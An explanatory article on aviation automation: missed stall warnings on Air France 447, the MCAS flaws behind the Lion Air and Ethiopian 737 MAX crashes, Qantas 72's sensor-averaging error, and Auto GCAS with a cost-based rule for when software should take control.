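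*The unnoticed zoo* describes the best-known laboratory result, in which Macdonald and Lavie found that 21 of 28 people noticed an unexpected tone during an easy task, but only seven did during a demanding one. However, Murphy and colleagues found no such effect in four experiments that used listening tasks, so the effect may depend on the eyes being busy, as a pilot's are. The tone in Macdonald and Lavie's experiment was also irrelevant to the participants' task, whereas a stall warning matters to a pilot's. Their experiment shows that people can miss a clear sound, but we can't use it to estimate how often pilots miss a stall warning.

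Evidence from flying supports the same conclusion. *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making* cites simulator and real-flight studies in which Dehais and colleagues attributed missed alarms to limits on central mental resources. If they are right, replacing a visual alarm with an audible one does not guarantee that an overloaded pilot will notice it.

A monitoring system might one day detect when a pilot misses an alarm. *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, a paper on air traffic control, describes a brain response called the P300 that weakens when people miss a sound. Researchers can use it after a test to compare alarm designs. Detecting a single missed alarm as it happens is much harder, because the signal is faint against the brain's other electrical activity.

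The crew of Flight 447 seems at least as likely to have disbelieved the stall warning as to have not heard it. As the warning began, the pilot flying selected maximum thrust, which was part of the response he had learned for an approaching stall. Reports from 17 similar events show that other crews noticed the warning, but many thought it was inconsistent with their situation. A louder alarm or a vibrating seat might alert a pilot who has not heard the warning, but a pilot who thinks it is false needs a reason to believe it.

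Designers can also counter tunnel vision by removing information. On Flight 447, the computers could have replaced the flight director bars with a command to lower the nose as soon as the stall warning sounded. The pilot would then have seen an instruction that agreed with the alarm instead of one that conflicted with it.

### What the machine could have done

Disconnecting the autopilot was better than letting it chase false speeds. In 1996, a blocked probe on a Birgenair Boeing 757 made the captain's speed read 350 knots during the climb. The autopilot raised the nose and the autothrottle reduced power, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea. But disconnection was not the only safe response. The A330 still had good data of other kinds:

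| Response | Data needed | Condition of the data | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold pitch and power | Pitch, bank, weight and engine settings | Sound | True speed could change unnoticed |
| Explain the fault | Disagreement between the speeds; speed over the ground | Sound | Busy crew may not read the message |
| Block nose-up commands at an angle-of-attack limit | Angle of attack and speed | Angle usable until 02:11:45; two speeds valid from 02:10:46 | A faulty sensor could take control from a pilot who is flying safely |
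| Block nose-up commands at a pitch limit | Pitch | Sound | Could prevent a necessary pull-up |

**Holding pitch and power** looks the most promising. When BEA simulated the first part of the emergency without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft slowly rolled left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. A simple function could have kept the wings level, held the nose near its earlier 2.5 degrees and brought the engines up to the power needed for level flight. None of this requires an airspeed reading. The longest continuous loss in the 13 other cases was 3 minutes and 20 seconds, so the function would have needed to last only a few minutes. It would suit steady cruise much better than an approach, when the right pitch and power keep changing.

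**Explaining the fault** was also possible. BEA's worked example has an A330 flying at 461 knots into a 30-knot headwind, so its speed over the ground is 431 knots. If ice makes the computed airspeed fall to 182 knots, the computers must infer a tailwind of

431 − 182 = 249 knots

A 30-knot headwind cannot turn into a 249-knot tailwind within seconds. A computer could use that impossible change to identify the speed reading as false, even if all three probes iced up together and gave matching readings.

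About three hours after the crash, a maintenance officer read the messages the aircraft had automatically sent to Air France and said the problem seemed to lie in the Pitot probes. The pilots' screen listed the systems they had lost but never indicated that the speed readings were unreliable. Both pilots recognised the loss of speed readings within seconds, so naming the fault would probably not have been enough. The on-screen message also needed to include the pitch and power to set.

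**Blocking the nose-up command** would have been the most direct protection, and the A330 does this in normal operation. The angle-of-attack sensors were still working when the aircraft approached the stall, but the correct limit depends on speed. With a falsely low speed, the computers could set the limit too high and allow a stall. They could always apply the stricter cruise limit, but near the ground this might prevent a pilot from getting the lift he needs. False angle-of-attack data can also make a machine push down the nose of an aircraft that is flying normally, as happened on the Boeing 737 MAX. A pitch limit needs neither speed nor angle-of-attack data, but it does not rule out a stall, because an aircraft that is falling fast can be stalled with its nose only slightly raised.

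### Probes, training and backup speeds

The most direct remedy was a better probe. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that Airbus and Air France knew of the probe's weaknesses and began modifying aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. The European regulator had judged the failure serious but decided not to require replacement.

French courts have disagreed about how much responsibility Air France and Airbus bear in light of this history. A lower court acquitted both in 2023. CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* reports that an appeals court convicted them on 21 May 2026, and that Airbus said it would appeal. The presiding judge held that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes in which the pilots acted, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*.

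Both copilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but at low altitude and without the many messages the crew received in the accident. Air France pilots told investigators that the exercise surprised them little or not at all. Stall training was also at low altitude, and the pilots knew the stall was coming. Simulators of the time could not reproduce a full stall faithfully, because their data came from normal flight. After the crash, an international working group led by the Royal Aeronautical Society called for training that surprises pilots and teaches them to recover from unusual attitudes, in aircraft as well as simulators. US and European rules now require airline pilots to train for such upsets.

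Computers can also estimate the missing airspeed from other measurements. At a known weight and in steady flight, an aircraft's angle of attack indicates roughly how fast it must be flying to support its weight, so a computer can display a safe speed range without the Pitot probes. Airbus offers a backup speed scale that works this way. Ground speed, corrected for the last reliable wind data, gives a separate estimate. BEA used ground speed, wind and temperature to reconstruct Flight 447's airspeed, and the result matched the valid recorded values well.

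The benefit of either change will be hard to measure from accident records. All 13 crews in BEA's comparison recovered without the new training, so a run of safe outcomes since it was introduced would prove little. Simulator trials could show more if they measured how quickly pilots set a safe pitch and power after an unexpected failure.

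## The Boeing 737 MAX and Qantas 72: automation that overrode pilots on false data

Software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners acted on bad data and kept pushing the nose down while the pilots pulled it up, whereas the computers on Air France 447 rejected bad data and handed control back to the pilots. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, the software relied on a single faulty sensor. In 2008, false data had also caused Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus with three such sensors, to pitch down. Nobody died, but at least 119 people were hurt.

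### What MCAS was for

Boeing's software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and at a high angle of attack they add lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity. The pilot can then bring the wing closer to a stall with less pull on the controls. Certification rules require the controls to get heavier as a stall approaches. MCAS restored the heavier feel by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Code7700, a website written by a professional pilot, describes this as an electronic fix that imitates an aerodynamic behaviour.

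The aim was close to that of Boeing's usual soft limits, but the control logic allowed something much stronger:

1. MCAS operates only when the pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up.
2. It reads the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors. If the angle is too high, it moves the stabiliser nose-down for up to about nine seconds.
3. If the pilot presses the electric trim switches on the control wheel, MCAS stops.
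4. Five seconds after the pilot releases the switches, MCAS starts again if the reading is still too high, with a full new allowance of movement.

With a sensor stuck at a high reading, each correction by the pilot therefore made way for another activation.

Boeing first intended MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed and let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. During flight testing, the company extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser must move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. Flight recorder data in EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), from Ethiopia's accident investigators, show the stabiliser moving this far in nine seconds, from 4.6 to 2.1 units, where one unit is one degree and zero is fully nose-down.

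The same data imply that the captain's switches moved it back at roughly 0.2 units a second. Undoing one full activation would take

2.5 ÷ 0.2 = 12.5 seconds

Suppose a pilot trims for only three seconds after each activation. He recovers 0.6 units, and the next activation removes up to 2.5. Starting from 4.6 units, the stabiliser would reach its nose-down stop during the third activation, less than 40 seconds after the first one began.

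Boeing relied on the pilot to prevent this. Its safety assessment assumed that a pilot would react to an unexpected trim movement within three or four seconds, depending on the account. It therefore rated a false activation as "major", a less serious class than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and this rating made a single sensor acceptable, with the pilot in effect as its backup. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that the system was largely unknown before the first crash.

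A pilot had several ways to resist MCAS, with very different effects:

| Pilot's action | Effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the column | Raises the nose with the elevators but does not stop MCAS | The pull needed grows as the stabiliser moves |
| Press the electric trim switches | Stops MCAS and moves the stabiliser back | MCAS can restart after five seconds |
| Set the two cutout switches | Stops all electric movement of the stabiliser | The pilot loses electric trim too |
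| Turn the trim wheel by hand | Moves the stabiliser without electric power | Very heavy at high speed |

The behavior in the first row could mislead experienced 737 pilots, because in other situations pulling hard on the column interrupts automatic nose-down trim. Boeing designed MCAS to bypass that interruption because the system had to work while the pilot was pulling.

### Lion Air 610 and the flight before it

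Lion Air's faulty sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had miscalibrated it while refurbishing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Mechanics should have checked the sensor after fitting it, and investigators questioned whether they had.

The aircraft had the same trouble on its next flight, from Bali to Jakarta on the evening before the crash, according to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency. The *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and did not stop. MCAS then began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, travelling off duty in the cockpit, helped the two at the controls. The captain used the cutout switches, and the crew trimmed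 by hand for the rest of the flight. The third pilot may have found it easier to see what was happening because he did not have to fly or use the radio.

After landing, the crew reported disagreements in speed and altitude in the defect log but left out the stick shaker and their use of the cutout switches. Engineers did not fix the fault, and the pilots who took the aircraft the next morning did not know how the previous crew had dealt with it.

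On Flight 610 the stick shaker started again just after take-off, and MCAS activated once the flaps were up. The captain countered it about 20 times with his trim switches without identifying the cause. He then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter trim inputs. The stabiliser moved further nose-down with each cycle, until the first officer could no longer hold the nose up. The aircraft hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off.

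The handover fits the arithmetic above, because only long corrections can offset MCAS indefinitely. The captain was apparently making the right correction by feel. If he had known what he was correcting for, he could have told his colleague to keep trimming until the column felt light, or to use the cutout switches.

### Ethiopian 302

Within days of the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA warned airlines that one false sensor could cause repeated nose-down trim. They told crews to respond with the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes the cutout switches. Aviation Week points out that regulators required airlines to pass on these instructions but did not require formal training. Four months later, the crew of Flight 302 had just over five minutes to apply them:

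| Time (UTC) | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Left angle-of-attack reading jumps, reaching 74.5 degrees; the right stays near 15 | Stick shaker starts on the captain's side |
| 05:39:23 | Autopilot engages on the third attempt, then lowers the nose | Captain orders the flaps up 22 seconds later |
| 05:39:56 | Autopilot disconnects | Captain pulls with increasing force |
| 05:40:00 | First MCAS activation: stabiliser goes from 4.6 to 2.1 units | Captain pulls with about 90 pounds; at 05:40:14 he trims up for two seconds |
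| 05:40:22 | Second activation | Captain trims up for nine seconds, to 2.3 units |
| 05:40:38 | Electric trim goes off | First officer twice suggests the cutout switches; captain agrees |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands a third movement; the stabiliser stays still | Captain asks the first officer to pull with him |
| 05:41:21 | Speed passes the 340-knot limit | Both pilots remark on the speed |
| 05:41:47 | Stabiliser still at about 2.3 units | First officer tries to trim by hand and says it is not working |
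| 05:43:11 | Electric trim is on again | Crew make two short nose-up inputs and try to engage the autopilot |
| 05:43:21 | Fourth activation: stabiliser goes from 2.3 to 1 unit | Both pull, but the nose drops |
| 05:43:44 | Recording ends at 500 knots, more than 40 degrees nose-down | |

The captain first used his trim switches 14 seconds after MCAS began to move the stabiliser, and the crew set the cutout switches after 38 seconds. Both times are far longer than the few seconds in Boeing's assessment. The first officer had only 361 flying hours, compared with the captain's 8,122, but he proposed the right action and the captain accepted it at once, so deference to the captain does not explain the delay.

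The false reading also caused problems unrelated to MCAS. It made the captain's speed and altitude read too low and disturbed the system that damps yaw, so the aircraft rocked gently from side to side. It produced a false minimum speed above the indicated speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate. The flight management computer stopped sending valid thrust commands but gave no explicit alert, and the engines stayed near take-off power. The crew faced what looked like several failures at once, with warnings that called for opposite responses. The stick shaker indicated low speed, a ground-proximity warning called for a pull-up, and an overspeed warning later indicated excessive speed.

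The aircraft had enough information to detect the fault. The two sensors disagreed by up to 59 degrees. As the aircraft accelerated, the left-hand computer calculated a stall-warning speed above the aircraft's maximum permitted speed, but no alert followed. Boeing had intended a message to warn pilots when the sensors disagreed, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which neither airline had bought.

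Once the electric trim was off, the pilots had to hold the nose up by pulling with an average force of 94 pounds. EAIB found that the nose rose when both pulled and fell when only one did. The stabiliser was still more than two units from where it had been before MCAS moved it, and the first officer could not turn the trim wheel, probably because of the high speed. The crew then seem to have turned the electric trim back on because it was the only way left to trim. They trimmed nose-up only briefly, and about five seconds after they stopped, MCAS moved the stabiliser for the last time.

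### Design, training and the crew

EAIB named MCAS as the cause of the Ethiopian crash. *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (AviationPros, 2023) reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board and France's BEA took the unusual step of disagreeing publicly. Both accepted Boeing's role but criticised EAIB for leaving out the crew's mistakes. The US board argued that correct use of existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane", even with MCAS pushing the nose down.

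The agencies also disagreed about why the sensor failed. EAIB blamed production defects, citing earlier electrical faults on the aircraft, whereas the US board thought a bird had probably broken off the vane. The sudden jump to 74.5 degrees and a fault light for the vane's heating fit a broken vane, though an electrical fault might produce them too. The cause matters for Boeing's factory and the airport's bird control, but much less for MCAS, because a design that cannot tolerate one false sensor reading will eventually fail.

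Those who fault the crew cite choices that are clear in the flight data. MCAS cannot operate with the flaps down, so it would not have activated if the crew had left them extended while the stick shaker was active. Less thrust would have kept the speed down and made the trim wheel easier to turn. The crew could also have trimmed for longer before setting the cutout switches. At about 0.2 units a second, returning from 2.3 units to the original 4.6 would have taken another 11 or 12 seconds. Boeing's bulletin included this option in a note, not in a numbered step.

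Most of these choices look obvious only to someone who knows what MCAS does. The crew had no reason to connect the flaps with the trim unless they knew that MCAS activates only when the flaps are up. The US and French criticism is strongest on thrust, because pilots practise setting pitch and power when their speed readings are unreliable. Code7700 goes further and argues that blaming the design hides a need for better pilot training.

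EAIB called the last activation unrecoverable, and SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes a nose-down force that became harder and eventually impossible to oppose. These accounts conflict less with the US board's than they seem to, because the crew could probably have saved the aircraft at 05:40 but probably not at 05:43.

The design is better judged by how often ordinary crews would succeed. Of the three crews that faced repeated false activations in airline service, only one recovered, and it had an extra pilot. By comparison, crews recovered from losing their speed readings in all 13 of the other A330 and A340 cases that BEA compared with Air France 447. Three flights are a small sample, but Boeing's assessment relied on the assumption that crews would succeed almost every time. Better training would have improved their chances, but it would not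 have made that assumption safe.

Indonesia's investigators weighed the causes similarly. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that they attributed the crash to nine factors acting together, including maintenance and training as well as the single sensor. Even so, the investigation's chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, told reporters that "everything points back to the manufacturer", according to The Phnom Penh Post. The newspaper also reports that, in messages from 2016, a Boeing test pilot described MCAS as "running rampant" in a simulator. The simulator itself may have been at fault, which weakens this evidence, but the messages were still a reason to re-examine MCAS.

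### What Boeing changed

Boeing announced the main changes to the software in its response to the Indonesian report:

| Change | Failure it addresses | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS acts only if both sensors agree | One false sensor could trigger it | Both sensors could be wrong in the same way |
| It acts only once in response to a false reading | Repeated activations could add up | One unneeded movement |
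| The column can always overcome its maximum movement | Pulling was not enough to hold the nose up | The pilot still has to notice and pull |

Boeing also updated its manuals and pilot training, because Lion Air's pilots had not been told how to respond to a malfunction, as Euronews (2019) reported. The FAA allowed the MAX back into service in November 2020.

Any one of the software changes would probably have prevented the Ethiopian crash. The first would have kept MCAS off because the sensors disagreed by 59 degrees. The second would have limited MCAS to a single movement of 2.5 units, which the captain could have trimmed away, and the third would have let him hold the nose up while he trimmed. The changes also back each other up. If both sensors stick at a high angle and agree, comparing them won't reveal the fault, but the other two limits still apply.

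Two sensors are enough for MCAS because it can safely switch itself off when their readings differ, without the computer having to identify which is wrong. A MAX without MCAS is still flyable, and the pilot loses only some of the extra heaviness in the controls near a stall. Airbus's protection has to keep working after a sensor fails, so its computers need a third reading to identify which of the other two is wrong.

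### Three sensors on Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet in clear, smooth air. The aircraft had three units that each measured the angle of attack and other flight data. At 04:40:26 UTC, one of them began sending *spikes*, brief false values mixed in with correct ones. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later. The captain flew by hand while stall and overspeed warnings sounded on and off.

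At 04:42:27, two minutes after the first false data, the aircraft suddenly pitched down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain immediately pulled back on his stick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds, after which it responded normally. It lost 690 feet before it began returning to its altitude. At 04:45:08 it pitched down again, this time to 3.5 degrees, and again did not respond to the captain's stick for at least two seconds.

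The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 received hospital treatment. The first dive threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling, because the aircraft was accelerating downwards faster than a falling person. At least 60 passengers were seated with their belts undone. The crew landed at Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, 50 minutes after the first dive.

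The computers had acted on their hard limit for the angle of attack. Normally they used the average of sensors 1 and 2, after checking both against sensor 3. If sensor 1 or 2 differed sharply from the others, they ignored the new readings and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. FlightGlobal explains the flaw: if another spike arrived just after those 1.2 seconds, the computers treated it as valid. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect:

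| Time | Sensor 1 | Sensors 2 and 3 | Value the computers use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 2° | 2° | 2° (average of 1 and 2) |
| 0 s: first spike | 50° | 2° | 2° (remembered) |
| 0.5 s: spike over | 2° | 2° | 2° (remembered) |
| 1.2 s: second spike | 50° | 2° | 26° (average of 1 and 2) |

At 26 degrees the wing would be deep in a stall, and pushing the nose down hard would be the right response. Two of the three sensors were correct throughout. The computers could have used the middle reading, as they do for airspeed. The middle of 50, 2 and 2 is 2, so neither spike would have had any effect. Averaging does help when the aircraft slips sideways, because sensors on opposite sides of the nose then give different readings.

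The spikes probably came from a processor that sometimes labelled one quantity's value as another, so an altitude could be sent as an angle of attack. The ATSB could not establish what triggered the fault. The units' built-in tests were not designed to detect it, so the false values reached the flight control computers marked as valid.

The pilots could do little to prevent the second dive. None of the early messages on their warning screen indicated that the flight controls might act on false data, and new messages arrived faster than they could clear them. Later, on the advice of the airline's maintenance staff, they switched off one of the three main flight control computers, but the warnings continued. The aircraft had already switched to alternate law three seconds after the second dive began, which removed its angle-of-attack protection, but the crew could not be sure the danger had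 passed. The captain flew the rest of the way by hand and descended cautiously in case the nose dropped again.

Airbus gave crews a procedure for the fault and then rewrote the software. ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes the new version, which still averages sensors 1 and 2 but uses extra consistency checks instead of holding a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. Qantas had the interim version on all its A330s by November 2009. According to ATSB (2011), Airbus also reviewed how the computers handled other kinds of data and added the lesson to its guidance for designers.

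The flaw had caused one such dive in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s, a rate of

1 ÷ 28,000,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

Certification rules generally allow a "hazardous" failure to occur at a rate of up to 10⁻⁷ per hour and a "catastrophic" one up to 10⁻⁹. The ATSB classed this failure as hazardous because it thought a worse outcome was very unlikely, so the aircraft met the standard. The failure rate is very uncertain because it is based on one event. The result also depends on the classification, since the same rate would have been about 36 times the catastrophic limit. Boeing's "major" rating for MCAS shows how much harm a wrong classification can do.

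### Is redundancy enough?

After the MAX crashes, many people concluded that Boeing should simply have used more sensors. The two aircraft make a useful test of that idea:

| | Ethiopian 302 | Qantas 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors fitted | 2 | 3 |
| How the software used them | Read one | Averaged two and checked them against the third |
| False sensors | 1 | 1 |
| Nose-down commands | Four, up to nine seconds each | Two; the first lasted under two seconds |
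| Effect of the pilot's pull | Too weak | None for about two seconds, then normal |
| Height above the ground at the first command | About 1,500 feet | Cruising at 37,000 feet |
| Deaths | 157 | 0 |

Using a second sensor would have prevented both MAX crashes. Qantas 72 shows that the protection from extra sensors also depends on the rule the computers use to combine the readings. Engineers had reviewed, simulated and tested that rule, but they had not fully considered a sensor that fails in rapid bursts. A fourth sensor would not have helped if the computers had still averaged the first two.

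Redundancy also fails when one cause affects every sensor, as ice did on Air France 447. Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*. Suppose that a system needs two sensors to agree, that each has a probability p of reading falsely high on a given flight, and that a fraction β of those failures affects both at once. The chance of a false activation is then roughly

p² + β · p

With invented values of p = 1 in 100,000 and β = 1%, the first term is 1 in 10 billion and the second is 1 in 10 million. Shared failures are therefore a thousand times as likely as coincidental ones, and a third sensor with the same weakness would barely reduce them. Evidence of a different kind, such as a comparison of the angle of attack with pitch, speed and climb rate, does reduce them. An AI co-pilot could have the same problem in its software, because three copies of one model given the same scene would probably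 make the same mistake.

No check catches every false reading, so the harm also depends on how long a false command lasts and whether the pilot can override it. On Qantas 72, the captain could not override the Airbus's computers for two seconds, but he then regained control with plenty of altitude. MCAS on the 737 MAX acted more slowly, but it moved the stabiliser repeatedly and close to the ground.

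Boeing's third change limits the software so that the pilot can always overcome it by pulling back. This therefore protects against faults that nobody has foreseen, but it also restricts what a machine can do when the pilot is wrong. The pilot of Air France 447 held his stick back for most of the fall, so software that he could overcome by pulling back could not have saved him. A system meant to rescue such a pilot needs more authority, and so it needs a much stricter test for when to act.

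## Automatic ground collision avoidance: taking control at the last moment

Many US fighters carry software that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. On the F-16, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The US Air Force has used it on the F-16 since late 2014, and the F-22 and F-35 also have versions of it. It is designed to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The pilot may be disoriented or absorbed in a target. A hard turn can also drain blood from the brain, leaving the pilot unconscious and unable to respond to a warning.

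### How Auto GCAS works

The system repeats a short calculation throughout the flight:

1. It works out where the aircraft is, how fast it is moving and in which direction.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now.
3. It compares that path with a stored map of terrain heights, plus a safety margin.
4. If the recovery path clears the terrain, it does nothing.
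5. If little room remains, it prompts the pilot to act.
6. If the pilot does not respond and almost no time is left, it flies the recovery.
7. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, it returns control to the pilot.

The second step lets the system wait so long. A fighter diving at a target is heading for the ground, so an alarm based on its present path would sound on every such attack. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) explains that the system instead calculates what would happen if the recovery started at that moment.

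The height needed depends on speed, dive angle and how hard the aircraft pulls. At a constant speed v and a constant load of n g, an aircraft diving at angle θ loses

h = (v²/g) · ln[(n − cos θ) ÷ (n − 1)]

before it is level. In March 2021 the software took over an F-22 that was diving at 42 degrees and about 800 miles per hour, 4,520 feet above the Pacific. For a 5 g pull, the formula gives a loss of about 2,700 feet. The aircraft came within 1,730 feet of the water, so it lost about 2,800. At 2 g it would have needed about 9,800 feet and hit the sea.

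### Why avoiding the ground comes third

Designers rank three requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and avoid the ground. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces an open-source version, explains that the system should switch itself off if, for example, it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is. MCAS, by contrast, kept acting on false readings from one sensor.

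A more detailed list in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) names several conditions in which Auto GCAS must not act. The likely reasons, and the rescues it may miss as a result, are easy to infer:

| Auto GCAS must not act | Likely reason | Possible missed rescue |
|---|---|---|
| When a subsystem it depends on has failed | The data may be false | A disoriented pilot with faulty equipment |
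| When the aircraft is too slow | A pull-up could cause a stall | A slow aircraft sinking towards a hill |
| At a very high angle of attack | A pull-up could deepen a stall | A stalled aircraft, like Air France 447 |
| During landing | It would prevent a normal landing | An aircraft descending short of the runway |
| During refuelling in the air | It could hit the tanker | A refuelling aircraft approaching high ground |

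The ranking cannot be absolute, because a system that never acted would do no harm and never interfere, but would also prevent no crashes. Designers have to decide how many unneeded takeovers they will accept to prevent a crash.

The pilot can still interrupt a recovery, start one himself, choose the level of protection or turn the system off. Being able to start a recovery could help a pilot who realises he is disoriented and no longer knows which way to pull.

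### Thirteen pilots saved

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system, which the company developed with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* attributes the same figures, as minimums, to the head of the company's Israeli branch. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps because its page is older.

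An incident in Alaska in June 2020 shows how a conscious pilot can need rescuing. According to an Air Force Safety Center summary in Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, an F-22 pilot flying on instruments was concentrating on one display. The aircraft rolled to 135 degrees, well past vertical, and its nose kept falling. The software took over at 13,520 feet above sea level and about 600 miles per hour, and the aircraft was about 2,600 feet above the ground when the recovery ended. The instruments showed the danger, but the pilot had tunnel vision, made worse by disorientation, and was not looking at them.

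Counting saves requires a judgement about what the pilot would otherwise have done. The Safety Center counts the Alaska and Pacific flights as saves, along with one over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016. Lockheed Martin counts only the Alaska flight, following a different office in the Department of Defense. In the 2016 case, an alert sounded at 1,540 feet while the aircraft was descending at 9,400 feet a minute, about ten seconds from the water. The pilot recovered without a takeover, so if this was a save, it came from the alert rather than from automatic control.

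It is also harder to judge whether an F-22 would have crashed without the system, because the F-22 version uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of following the terrain. The evidence is much stronger when the pilot is unconscious. Lockheed Martin describes an Arizona student pilot who fainted in a hard manoeuvre, came round as the software was rolling his F-16 upright, and then added to the pull-up himself.

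### Crashes it did not prevent

The Air Force Research Laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain, and the FAA VAIL Project reports no such accident in more than eight years among F-16s with the system. Neither claim covers aircraft without it, which according to Popular Science included about a third of the US Air Force's F-16s.

Taiwan has lost several F-16s that did not have Auto GCAS. One flew into a mountain in 2018, and NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) attributes losses in 2020 and 2022 to pilots fainting under high g. Another crashed into the sea in January 2026. Auto GCAS needs digital flight controls, but Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue ones, so engineers had to develop a hybrid flight control computer. *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports that new software has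 been in testing since July.

Auto GCAS would not necessarily have saved the aircraft lost in January. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that the system depends on the mission computer and cannot act if that computer fails. A month before that loss, another Taiwanese pilot fainted, and his aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before his wingman's repeated radio calls woke him. Advice worked only because the aircraft was high enough for him to regain consciousness in time.

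Auto GCAS is also the wrong remedy for some failures. Cohen (2024) reports in *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* that a US F-16C crashed after partly losing power. Auto GCAS assumes a sound aircraft, so after a power failure it may lack the data and working controls it needs to help.

### Why pilots leave it on

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so it saves lives only if they trust it enough to leave it on. The FAA VAIL Project notes that pilots turn off automatic systems that keep interfering. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, observe that pilots of private aircraft often ignore or disable terrain warnings too. Their team included test pilots and engineers who had worked on the F-16 and F-35 systems.

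Military research found that the software should pull up about as hard as a pilot would. If it pulls up more gently, it needs more height to recover, so it has to take over while a competent pilot still has time to make a sharper recovery. That pilot would consider the takeover unnecessary, even though the software had correctly calculated when its own recovery had to start.

NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command, reported in 2019 that early F-35 tests had produced no nuisance takeovers so far, but a test programme covers far less flying than years of service. No count of unneeded takeovers in service seems to be public, so the number per life saved cannot be calculated. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights*, the F-35 test director put "do no harm" first and also warned pilots against relying too heavily on the system.

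### A rule for taking over

The trade-off between unneeded takeovers and missed rescues can be written as a rule, using the same weighing of expected costs as ACAS X. Let

- p be the chance of a crash if the machine does nothing
- L be the loss from a crash
- e be the chance that a takeover prevents a crash that would otherwise happen
- F be the cost of an unneeded takeover.

If the machine does nothing, the expected loss is pL. If it takes over, there is a chance p that the takeover was needed, and it then fails with probability 1 − e. There is also a chance 1 − p that the takeover was unneeded. The expected loss is therefore

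p(1 − e)L + (1 − p)F

Taking over is better when this is less than pL, which simplifies to

peL > (1 − p)F

or

p > F ÷ (F + eL)

As an illustration, let a crash cost 1, let a takeover prevent 95% of crashes, and let an unneeded takeover cost 0.01. The threshold is

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.95) ≈ 1%

At that threshold, about 95 takeovers would be unneeded for every one that was needed. The ratio is this high because the example assumes that a crash is a hundred times as bad as an unneeded takeover. If unneeded takeovers lead pilots to switch the system off, F must also include the later crashes that the system would have prevented. Raising F to 0.2 raises the threshold to about 17%.

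A takeover can be worth trying even with a poor chance of success. If e falls to 0.3 and F stays at 0.01, the threshold is only about 3%. LeClair and colleagues propose that, in light aircraft, unusual speed, pitch or bank should not stop the system from acting, even if they make success less likely. Low speed would still be a good reason not to act if the manoeuvre itself could cause a crash.

### How long to wait

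The rule compares acting now with never acting, but the machine can also wait and decide later. Pilots who have seen the ground will begin to recover over time, so a pilot who still has not begun is more likely to crash. Waiting therefore makes p more certain but lowers e, because less room remains for a recovery.

Imagine 1,000 steep dives in which 50 pilots have not noticed the ground and the other 950 will recover by themselves. The numbers below are invented, with L = 1 and F = 0.01:

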